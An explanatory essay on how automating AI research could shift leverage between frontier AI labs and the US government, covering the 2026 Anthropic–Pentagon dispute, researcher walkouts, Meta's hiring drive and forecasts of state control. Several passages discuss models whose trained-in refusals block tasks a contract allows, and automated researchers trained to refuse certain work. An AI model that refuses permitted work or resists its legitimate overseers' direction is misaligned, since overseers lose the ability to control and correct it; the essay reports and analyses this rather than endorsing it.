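# How Automating AI Research Could Shift Power Between AI Companies and the State

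## What goes into building frontier AI, and who holds each part

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most such labs are American, so the state they deal with most is the US federal government, including its agencies, armed forces and courts. The military and the intelligence services want the best models. The labs need government support for chips, power, permits and access to foreign markets, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. The two sides also have disputes. In February 2026 the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) threatened to use emergency production powers to make Anthropic change its terms of service, and eventually designated the company a supply chain risk.

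How such disputes end depends on leverage, the ability to make the other side's preferred action damaging enough to it that it bargains instead. Much of a lab's leverage today comes from its researchers, who are hard to replace and free to leave. But AI systems now do a growing share of those researchers' work. What happens to the balance of power between the labs and the state if AI systems do most of it?

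### How a lab makes a model

The model a lab produces is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. They set how strongly each unit in an artificial neural network acts on the units it feeds, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the network's output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. Compute means chips, the data centres that house them and the power they use.

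Frontier labs publish little about how they build a model from start to finish. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi publishes nearly everything about its process. Its report *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives a usable picture of the steps, though the model it describes is some way behind the best.

Researchers begin by proposing changes to the network's design, the data or the training method, and somebody decides which proposals get time on the chips. The full-size run uses too much compute for trial and error, so researchers first train small models of several sizes, fit a trend to the results and extrapolate. The K2 Team set its learning rate (how far each training step shifts the weights) by a rule fitted in this way, and chose its mix of data by predicting test scores at full size. Experiments and other research take up most of the compute that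 labs use for development. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that final training runs were a small share of that compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai.

The extrapolations do not always hold. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab to describe experiments that succeed for reasons nobody can explain, and large runs that disappoint and need long analysis to find out why. On this account, much of the job is judgement under time pressure, with a fair amount of luck.

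The next stage is the large run, or pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The largest K2 model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Researchers watch the run for signs of failure, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes as tricky work that relies on rules of thumb and improvised fixes.

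Further training turns the raw model into a useful one. The K2 Team continued training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, then used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions, including one for search and another for using software tools. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the outcomes, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The team then merged all five versions into a single model in a few minutes. Researchers do the less mechanical work of this stage, such as building the practice tasks and checkers and deciding which weaknesses to train away.

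Developers test the model throughout the process. The merged K2 model performed poorly with unfamiliar agent software, so the team added a final round of training on demonstrations. At a frontier lab, managers then decide whether to release the model, and to whom. The lab's own staff usually get it first. A lab's best model is often an internal model, meaning one that the lab uses before release or never releases.

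### What a state could take

| Input | Who holds it now | What a state could do |
|---|---|---|
| People | Labs employ them; nobody owns them | Hire them, or ease or tighten their visas. It cannot order good work |
| Tacit knowledge | Researchers, and the teams they form | Very little directly. It moves only with people |
| Code and written methods | The lab | Order a copy handed over |
| Data | The lab, though much of the raw text is public | Order a copy. It cannot order users to keep supplying more |
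| Compute | Partly the labs, largely the companies that rent it to them | Buy it, rent it, seize it or redirect new chips. It cannot copy it |
| Weights | The lab | Order a copy, and run it on any large enough set of chips |
| Money | Investors, lenders and customers | Supply it, guarantee loans, or frighten it away |

Model weights are the easiest of these parts to take. The final weights of the largest K2 model total 758 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Frontier labs do not publish the size of their weights, but a government could easily store even a model many times larger. A lab that hands over a copy also keeps the original, so it can go on selling the model. But weights become outdated. In the escalation jhallard imagines, a model that the state extracts falls behind the frontier within a quarter. A government that wants to stay at the frontier therefore needs to be able to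 build the next model, as well as have a copy of the last one.

Part of that ability is written down. The K2 release includes 17 code repositories, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), which gives some idea of how much a team can document. Frontier labs keep the equivalent material private. For example, frontier models now go through a stage between pre-training and the final training, but *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) notes that little has been published about how labs build it. Secrecy offers little protection against a government that can demand documents. But methods depend on the systems they were built for. Any lab can use new chips, jhallard argues, whereas an improvement designed around one lab's architecture may be hard to fit into another's.

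The rest is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and often cannot. It includes a sense of which small-scale results will hold at full scale, or of when an odd fluctuation in a training run matters. jhallard argues that much of a lab's most valuable intellectual property is tacit and "can't be seized and transferred". This is an insider's judgement rather than a measurement, and the K2 release is weak evidence against it, since its recipe yields a strong model. But a recipe only describes an existing model, and a frontier lab's position depends on developing new ones.

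Data falls somewhere in between. A state could copy a lab's stored text, and the lab could use software to generate more of some kinds. About 10 trillion of the tokens the K2 Team prepared for pre-training were generated this way. A lab also learns from its users' preferences and the unusual cases they bring, but only while they keep using its products.

Compute is physical, and governments have long experience with physical assets. A data centre has a fixed location within some government's jurisdiction and draws power from a grid that the state regulates. In many cases the lab rents its compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024 and rented what it used, and describes SpaceX renting data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. OpenAI committed itself to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026, but a state can spend large sums too, and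 it can put pressure on a data centre's owner without acting against the lab. The state's main difficulty is time, since jhallard estimates that a government could repurpose existing capacity in weeks but that new orders of chips take months or years.

Researchers, unlike data centres, can quit, and in California, where noncompete agreements are unenforceable, they can join a rival soon afterwards. Many of the most important researchers are already rich, so offering them more money does less to keep them. The state could replace a lab's board and chief executive and still be unable to make the people below them try hard. It is less clear how many people this argument covers, since frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, while jhallard has a much smaller core in mind and uses 200 as an illustrative figure. Labs don't have a secure hold on researchers either. Researchers move in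 both directions between rich and poor labs, as Epoch AI points out, and take ideas with them.

The US government can put pressure on AI companies in several ways. It can award or withhold contracts, invoke the Defense Production Act (a 1950 law for steering private industry towards national defence), grant or refuse licences for power and construction, and change the rules on exporting chips and models. It can also speed up or hold back the visas that many lab employees depend on. The most extreme option is nationalisation, meaning state ownership or day-to-day control of a lab. The Cairo Review describes this as much less likely than a slow tightening of access rules and reporting duties for companies that stay private.

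### Three stages of research automation

Research automation means AI systems doing AI research: writing code, running experiments, reading results, and choosing what to try next. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides this work into more than sixty tasks and rates the automation of each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. Three stages of automation are enough for analyzing its effects on power.

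At the tool stage (levels 1 and 2 on Epoch AI's scale), the model helps with tasks such as drafting a piece of code or tracking down an error. The researcher directs the work and reviews everything the model produces, so the work would stop if the researcher left.

In the next stage, AI does most tasks under human direction. At level 3, it does large chunks of the work while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At level 4, it takes a broad request, such as finding out why a training run keeps crashing, and does most of the work end to end while a person corrects and approves it. By their own measures, Anthropic and OpenAI are now in this stage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher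 a few days.

In the last stage, AI becomes an automated researcher, a system that can do everything a skilled AI researcher does, including choosing what to work on. OpenAI aims to have one by March 2028, and Fortune (2026) describes the goal as a system that could set its own research questions. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, similarly considers an AI fully autonomous once it forms the research objectives as well as pursuing them.

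A lab moves from one stage to the next gradually. *ZGCM-1* found that AI could run experiments with high autonomy, but humans still did most of the design of new architectures and learning algorithms. The last tasks AI takes over will probably be those that depend most on tacit knowledge, so a lab could automate nine-tenths of its work and still depend on the few people who do the rest.

The ability to do AI research and the authority over it can also belong to different parties. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) distinguish choosing a research direction from approving steps that are hard to undo, such as starting a costly training run or deploying a model. People at the labs still do both. A company with automated researchers might reserve approval for its executives indefinitely, which would leave very few people with influence over what the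 company does.

Full automation would also change this list of inputs, because labs would get research labour by running chips. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one frontier developer's current compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems. Unlike human researchers, these systems could not resign, and a state could copy their weights and seize the compute they run on.

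There are four main positions on who would gain power as AI research is automated. The first is that scarce researchers protect a lab from the state, because coercion drives them away and ruins what the state wanted to control. jhallard makes this argument but also presents the second position, that automation removes the protection, because a lab where 15 executives run automated research looks much like the defence contractors that governments already know how to manage. The third is that early automation increases the lab's lead, because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, and the state comes to depend on a company it can neither match nor replace. The fourth is that power passes to whoever owns the computers, because automated research would reach a compute bottleneck, where more research labour adds little because experiments must wait for compute.

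## The case that scarce researchers protect a lab from the state

Model weights go out of date, so a state that takes control of a lab needs the lab's researchers to keep working well. If coercion would make them slow down or leave, a government that expects this has a reason to bargain instead.

jhallard makes the argument at most length, in a thought experiment that starts from the real dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War and carries on into invention. The scenario grants the state a great deal. jhallard assumes that a government with enough at stake will rewrite the law or use emergency powers, so no court comes to the lab's rescue. If coercion still fails on that assumption, the reason must lie in how labs work.

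### How coercion could defeat itself

In the scenario, the government first makes a modest demand. It wants the restrictions removed from its contract for a model it already uses. The lab refuses, so the government uses the Defense Production Act to put its own order first, on terms it sets. The government gets the model without the restrictions, but within a year that model may be worse than what skilled hobbyists run at home.

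The government therefore comes back for the newest model and gets it without the disputed terms. But the model refuses requests that look like part of an automated targeting system, and it won't sort what appear to be intercepted emails and phone calls in English. The lab trained these refusals into the weights, so changing the contract doesn't remove them. When the government demands a retrained version that is just as capable but doesn't refuse, the lab answers that no such product exists, and that nobody could write a specification for one because researchers don't fully understand how a model's intelligence relates to the training that restrains it. The lab loses this dispute too and delivers the retrained model.

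In jhallard's account, the damage starts when employees stop working late, write memos to protect themselves and show less initiative, though nobody goes on strike. The retraining takes twice as long as it should. Over a month, three or four important people resign. They are probably senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, because the order directly affects their work and they can afford to leave. Managers reorganise their teams, newcomers take over systems they don't yet understand, and the delay spreads to projects that have nothing to do with the government.

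The lab then runs short of money. Investors value labs on the assumption that progress will keep speeding up (jhallard puts valuations at 25 times revenue), and the labs have committed to buying billions or tens of billions of dollars' worth of compute. A public fight with the president's administration, followed by resignations, lowers what investors will pay, and the lab struggles to meet its compute commitments. The government can't let it fail, because the cloud companies behind those contracts would suffer too, so it guarantees the lab's debts in return for board seats. Classified projects follow, and security clearances divide the staff into those who may discuss the work and those who may not. Employees who came for the money see their shares fall and leave as well. Customers drift to rivals, and the lab stops learning from their use of its products. The government ends up controlling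 a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

A few resignations would matter so much because researchers differ enormously in value and labs' leads are short. jhallard estimates that a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn fifty times as much as one at the 75th, and that a handful of particular people can decide whether a lab is a leader or merely average. In early 2026, jhallard put the American labs about seven months ahead of the Chinese ones. On that figure, an American lab that works at half speed for six months loses three months of its seven-month lead.

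People do work less hard for a boss they resent, but the financial collapse is more doubtful, since a government that guarantees a lab's debts might calm its investors. The argument also covers only part of what a state wants. As jhallard accepts, armed forces often prefer a hardened, reliable system to the newest one, and the frontier matters most in fields such as cyberwarfare, where small advantages add up. The scenario also assumes that labs will go on depending on people, which jhallard expects to become less true as they automate, and that no lab is both at the frontier and willing to do what the government asks. jhallard writes that "the game collapses" if such a lab exists.

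### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

The real dispute tested that second assumption almost at once. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms barred using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

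Amodei refused a day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force the safeguards out. He pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats its product as essential. He also promised that if the department dropped Claude, Anthropic would help it change suppliers without disrupting military operations, which suggests the company was not determined to use all its leverage.

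The department chose the label, and on 6 March its chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. By the company's own account, the label did limited damage to its other business. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation applied only to Claude's use in work for the department, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected.

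Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws, and the courts disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco permanently blocked one set of measures. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, under her ruling, the Pentagon may reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, but may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for refusing and for criticising the government in public. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing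 that the law does not count a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

In jhallard's scenario, control over training lets the lab resist even after it loses its contract terms. Katsas's reasoning bears directly on this because, in the court case, two judges accepted the same control as a good reason to shut the lab out.

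In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected in late November that the court would agree, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon has stopped using Claude, but 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, reports that removing it took longer than the August target because it was built into so many systems.

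Researchers did act during the dispute, mostly at other companies. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse the same two uses. The signers wrote that the department was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this only works while nobody knows where the others stand (quoted in Reece, 2026).

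The Pentagon still found companies willing to supply it with AI. OpenAI reached an agreement within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks, and seemed to accept terms that Anthropic had turned down. Nolan found one resignation at OpenAI over the deal, by Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, for AI on classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

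Google is the better test of what staff can do, because some of them tried hard to stop the contract. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how Turner fought it from the inside, took the matter to Dean and the chief executive, and left after Google signed. A Google director resigned in June over the company's military contracts (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). The research engineer Sofia Liguori and the researcher Andreas Kirsch also left DeepMind in October. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a BBC report, gives some idea of why others stayed. Liguori said that colleagues feared reprisals and career damage, and that her contract in principle forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life.

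These departures are few for a company of Google's size, and Google has kept the contract. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose", with wording against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seems to have no power to veto what the Pentagon does with its models. Most staff may therefore stay even when hundreds of them object. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and nobody has shown how many of the signatories would have resigned.

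In 2018, Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse aerial surveillance images, and helped persuade the company not to renew its contract. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work, as Nolan notes, so the objections had little effect on what the military got.

The technology chiefs of the Pentagon and its contractor Palantir have suggested that losing Claude did the state little harm, though both have an interest in saying so. The Pentagon's Emil Michael told reporters in September that about 90 per cent of the move away from Claude was complete, and that depending on a single model had been a mistake whoever made it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that users of Maven, now an intelligence platform run by Palantir, prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT. Palantir's Shyam Sankar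 said that the change had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*.

There are signs that the change was not so painless. The Cairo Review mentions reports from early June that the National Security Agency, part of the same department, was using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A lab with the best model for a job evidently keeps some leverage even over a government that has blacklisted it. An official also told Vincent that work which takes 20 minutes with Claude at home takes four hours on government systems, where staff can't build AI agents or connect the models to their email. The department set those limits itself, which fits jhallard's view that official control slows things down.

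The dispute did not test the central part of jhallard's argument. The government never took over Anthropic or made it retrain Claude, so Anthropic's researchers had no order to resist and no takeover to quit over. The dispute did disprove the assumption that no frontier lab would be willing. Anthropic also kept releasing leading models after the designation, so a public fight with the executive branch is not enough by itself to start the decline that jhallard describes.

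### The OpenAI staff revolt of 2023

The clearest case of researchers and engineers getting their way by threatening to leave did not involve a government. On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any employees who followed him. Within three days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. One of them was the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

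The board had full legal authority to do what it did and to appoint whomever it liked to run the company, but little of the company would have remained. This is a small-scale example of jhallard's mechanism, in which a threat was enough.

But the threat was believable for several reasons, few of which would apply in a conflict with a state. The staff were nearly unanimous, and they could all move to a company that already had the compute and extensive rights to OpenAI's technology. They also had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. And they were trying to keep their chief executive, with the support of most of the management.

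The staff's opponent was also weak. A nonprofit board of a few people had no other staff to call on, no money of its own to hold out with, and no influence over Microsoft. The US government is a large customer of Microsoft and regulates it, so it could have pressed the company to withdraw its offer. The government could also have waited for months. The revolt shows that staff can discipline a board, but not that they can defeat a determined state. The letters of 2026, which nearly 900 people signed without stopping either company, suggest that defeating a state is much harder.

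Even a successful walkout to Microsoft would have left the team in the same country, under the same laws. A government that wants a capability and doesn't mind which company supplies it does not lose researchers when they move between American labs.

### What Meta's money bought

A state that couldn't force researchers to work might try to lure them with money. Meta's 2025 hiring campaign is the closest thing to a test of that approach, because Meta already had vast amounts of compute and was willing to pay extremely large sums.

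In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a firm that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new research group. It then approached researchers at the leading labs individually. Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior roles came with such offers. The New York Times reported a package of about $250 million over four years for one 24-year-old researcher. jhallard describes packages "reaching into the dozens of millions", which is probably closer to what most of the top researchers received.

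Many people accepted, including several from OpenAI and DeepMind. But jhallard judged in early 2026 that Meta still had not rejoined the top American labs, and at the end of the year the strongest public models still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. jhallard's explanation is that a good team depends on a particular combination of researchers, leaders, resources and purpose, and that a group of expensive hires may never become one. If that is right, a government that hired the same people would have the same trouble. It would also be unlikely to pay as well.

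One company's bad year is weak evidence. Meta started behind and reorganised its AI work repeatedly. The team it assembled in the summer of 2025 may also need more time to produce its best model. A state could avoid Meta's problem by keeping a working team where it is and changing only who gives it instructions.

Meta's recruiting campaign also weakens jhallard's argument because OpenAI and DeepMind lost well-known researchers to it and remained at the frontier. OpenAI had already survived a worse loss, when a group of senior employees left over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic. jhallard's spiral begins with three or four resignations, and frontier labs have repeatedly absorbed more than that. They may have managed it because the people who stayed still wanted to be there and new recruits were eager to join. A lab under government orders might have neither advantage, but then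 the damage would come from a general loss of morale, and losing famous researchers would matter less than the argument suggests.

### How a state might keep researchers at work

States have managed scientists they could not easily replace before. In the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the US Army ran laboratories full of independent-minded physicists, restricted what they could say to each other and censored their letters. The physicists worked extremely hard, largely because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, who left in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up, is usually described as the only scientist who quit the project on grounds of conscience.

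Those physicists shared the government's aim, so the case shows what a state can do with willing people. A war, or a Chinese model clearly ahead of the American ones, might quickly persuade many AI researchers that working for the government was right. Even when Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, he began his statement by stressing how much he wants AI to defend the United States. Many of the senior Manhattan Project scientists returned to their universities when the urgency passed in 1945, but the Los Alamos laboratory carried on and helped build the hydrogen bomb within seven years. A state that is willing to wait that long can therefore rebuild a team after senior researchers leave.

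Control over visas also gives the government direct power over some researchers. jhallard describes how it could use visas to favour labs that cooperate, or demand security clearances for certain kinds of work and then exempt its preferred companies. A researcher whose right to stay in the country depends on a job can't resign as freely as a citizen. But threatening researchers' visas only works if the government is prepared to send them abroad, where a foreign lab could hire them. jhallard thinks manipulating visas might do more harm than seizing chips or code.

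China is a useful comparison because its government has far more power over private companies. The Cairo Review argues that even there, a nationalised lab could fall behind if it lost its best researchers or answered mainly to officials, however much compute the state gave it. Chinese policy documents emphasise attracting talent, reforming pay and letting people move between companies and institutes, so Beijing apparently takes the problem seriously. This gives jhallard's argument some support in a country where the law hardly restrains the state.

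Whether scarce researchers can protect a lab depends largely on how the state acts. Openly seizing one lab would alarm investors in all of them and give researchers everywhere a reason to consider leaving the country. Dropping one lab and rewarding its rivals, as the Pentagon did in 2026, leaves researchers with attractive jobs nearby and little reason for a general revolt. The gradual tightening predicted in The Cairo Review would work in a similar way. It would start with reporting and testing, then add permission for certain releases, and later bring classified projects and government priority on chips and power. Because each stage is a small change from the one before, researchers who would resign over a takeover may not think any single step justifies resigning.

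## The case that automation removes that protection

A lab's researchers protect it only while it needs them, and every frontier lab is trying to reduce the number it needs. jhallard treats this as the main threat to the argument that scarce researchers protect a lab, and credits Herbie Bradley with pointing it out on Twitter. If the threat is real, the government only has to wait until the lab can manage without its researchers, rather than find a way to keep resentful ones at work.

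### From 200 researchers to 15 executives

jhallard expects AI to take over a lab's work in a rough order. Jobs in support, operations and finance shrink first, and software engineering follows as coding models improve. Nobody knows, jhallard writes, whether AI can then replace the core researchers, whose tacit knowledge keeps the lab at the frontier. The lab may not shrink at first, because AI makes each researcher more productive and so more worth hiring. But the number of people it could not do without goes down.

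Automation also shifts authority. A human research team settles many small questions on its own, such as which odd results to trust or how quickly to deal with a dubious request. When AI systems do the research, the people who instruct them settle those questions, and at a heavily automated lab those people are mostly executives.

Governments know how to pressure executives. They can demand board seats, force out a chief executive, tighten regulation or threaten personal liability. These methods work on a named person with a position to lose, but they do little to hundreds of researchers, who can frustrate an order just by going home on time. jhallard therefore contrasts two labs, using illustrative numbers. One depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers and would stop functioning under pressure. In the other, 15 executives oversee automated research, and a government could manage the lab much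 as it manages a defence contractor.

In jhallard's scenario of escalating demands, though, management gives in to the government every time but then can't make the staff work well. With automation, executives who gave in to an order to strip a model of its refusals could pass the job to AI systems, which don't resign or write memos to protect themselves. The government would get its model, and the lab could still build the next one. This assumes that the AI systems comply. A lab could train its automated researchers to refuse such work, but whoever controlled the lab could try to reverse that training.

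jhallard sketches four ways the struggle might end. In three of them the United States loses some of its lead: the government backs one favoured lab and competition weakens, or the labs compete to please officials, or researchers and investors go abroad. In the fourth, the government waits until automation has made the labs manageable, and then takes control through their boards. jhallard calls this "nationalization by patience" and thinks it perhaps the most likely outcome in the long run, since the state could end up with a lab that is still at or near the frontier.

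A government may be unwilling to wait. jhallard concedes that political incentives favour acting now, and an administration with a few years left in office has little reason to leave the gains to its successor. Waiting also gives the lab time to grow stronger in other ways.

### What a walkout would cost

Much depends on what the remaining people do. Suppose that 60 per cent of a lab's researchers leave in protest. If people do all the research, and those who leave are as productive as everyone else, the lab loses 60 per cent of its research labour.

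Now suppose that AI supplies 90 per cent of the labour and people supply 10 per cent, and that the two are interchangeable. The same walkout removes 60 per cent of the human labour, so the lab loses 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 per cent, of its total labour. It could make that up by running a few more AI systems, if it had the chips.

But the people who remain may do something AI can't. If a person has to judge each result before the lab builds on it, a lab with 40 per cent of its judges left can use only 40 per cent of the results, and the rest of the AI systems' work goes unassessed. The loss is again as much as 60 per cent, though it could be smaller if the remaining judges dropped the least promising projects or checked less carefully.

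AI does 90 per cent of the work in both of the last two cases, so we can tell little from that figure alone about how well the staff protect the lab. That depends mainly on whether AI can replace the particular people who leave. Economists describe the range between the extremes with a formula in which research output equals (0.1 × H^r + 0.9 × A^r)^(1/r). H is the fraction of human labour that remains (here 0.4), A is the fraction of AI labour that remains (here 1), and r equals 1 − 1/s, where s is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one kind of labour replaces the other.

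| How well AI can replace the people who leave | Loss of research output |
|---|---|
| Perfectly | 6% |
| Fairly well (s = 1) | 9% |
| Poorly (s = 0.5) | 13% |
| Very poorly (s = 0.2) | 32% |
| Not at all | Up to 60% |

On these numbers, a mass walkout would cut the lab's output by only about an eighth, even if AI is a poor substitute for people. A state might well accept that loss. Staff keep most of their old leverage only if some of the remaining human work is nearly impossible to replace.

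jhallard allows for this. The last 50 people in the building might be those whose judgement AI can't reproduce, and they might then keep enormous leverage indefinitely. Automation would have concentrated the researchers' power instead of removing it. At a lab with 200 essential people, 120 would have to leave to take away 60 per cent of them, but at a lab with 50, 30 would be enough, and 30 people can reach an agreement over dinner. The government would also find 50 people easier to deal with. It could learn what each of them wants, and offer money, honours or a say in how it uses the models. How many such people remain depends on which research tasks still need a human.

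The people who leave in the example are all average, but those who leave a real lab may not be. If everyone who could do one essential job quit together, the work could stop. In jhallard's scenario, senior alignment researchers quit first, so a lab that automated everything except alignment would still be exposed to the resignations that a government order is most likely to cause.

### Why fewer people make a lab easier to seize

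American governments have long worked through executives when they wanted control of a company. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and his commerce secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running them for the United States. The Supreme Court ended the seizure within two months. In 2009 the Obama administration required General Motors' chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to step down as a condition of more federal aid.

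Intel, the chipmaker, is a more recent case. On 7 August 2025 President Trump publicly demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan met with him and kept his job, and about two weeks later Intel agreed to sell the government roughly a tenth of the company. The government paid with unspent grant money from a Biden-era chipmaking law, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* explains, so it didn't need a new vote in Congress. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that the government has often acquired shares in return for money that originally came with no ownership conditions.

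Pressure on one man, Intel's chief executive Lip-Bu Tan, got the government a large shareholding in two weeks. The government did not get control of Intel's work, since the deal included no board seat and required it to vote with the board on most matters. Threatening Tan also could not have made Intel's engineers produce better chips. At a fully automated lab, by contrast, the executives could order almost anything the company was able to do.

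Threatening, bribing or replacing a handful of people is practical in a way that doing so to an entire research organisation hardly is. The more automated a firm becomes, the easier it is to seize, whether openly or through a quiet agreement with its leaders, because there are fewer people to win over. This applies to anyone who wants control of the lab, including a foreign government, a faction on the board or an ambitious deputy.

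Executives might therefore regret replacing their staff with AI. They could give up this protection without intending to, because AI labour is cheaper, people slow down work that AI systems could do alone, and rivals are automating too. A far-sighted chief executive could keep researchers in essential roles to guard against a takeover, but this would be expensive and slow the company down, and a competitor that didn't do the same would gain an advantage.

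A small executive group might not be weak, however. Fifteen people can keep secrets and agree on a plan more easily than 200 can, and the heads of frontier labs have money, lawyers and political friends. The comparison with defence contractors is also less encouraging for the state than it sounds, because the Pentagon often keeps paying contractors that deliver late and over budget when nobody else makes the product.

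### The government project that Aschenbrenner forecast

In the best-known forecast of government control, the state steps in before AI research is fully automated. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in June 2024 in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

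Aschenbrenner expected the government's relationship with the labs to resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture that included the cloud companies. He did not think the state had to literally nationalise the labs. He argued that it would insist on being involved because private labs could not keep Chinese spies out, officials would not let a chief executive command a decisive weapon, and start-ups were not equipped to make wartime decisions about safety.

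In this forecast the government takes charge while it still needs those few hundred people, which on jhallard's account is the worst time to pressure them. Rapid automation of research follows in 2028 or 2029. The researchers would have to accept intense vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that they would share the government's sense of emergency, since he describes joining the project as a duty. The Manhattan Project shows that relying on a shared sense of emergency can work, but in 2026 hundreds of lab employees publicly opposed the Pentagon's terms for using AI.

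His idea spread quickly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits him with bringing it to a wide audience, and notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

One objection to comparing AI with the atomic bomb is that AI may be a general input, like electricity, steel, computing or the internet. Armed forces depend heavily on all of these, yet the government never took over the industries that supply them. It buys from those industries and keeps secret only the last few steps, such as the design of a particular bomber. If AI is similar, the government could leave the labs in private hands and protect its own applications. But a bomber's designs are useless to a country that can't build the plane, while stolen model weights work on any large enough set of chips. The state therefore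 has a reason to care about security inside the labs, though not necessarily to own them.

The 2025 essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* accepts that states will want control but dismisses nationalisation as too clumsy. It imagines two officials who visit each leading lab, say their bosses would just like to follow its progress, and add that they hope the matter never has to become official. The officials can hint at laws on exporting military technology and ask for more as AGI gets closer. The essay's author has no expertise in law or government, so the scenario is only a suggestion, but it describes a form of control that gives researchers almost nothing to resign over and needs the cooperation of only a few people at each lab.

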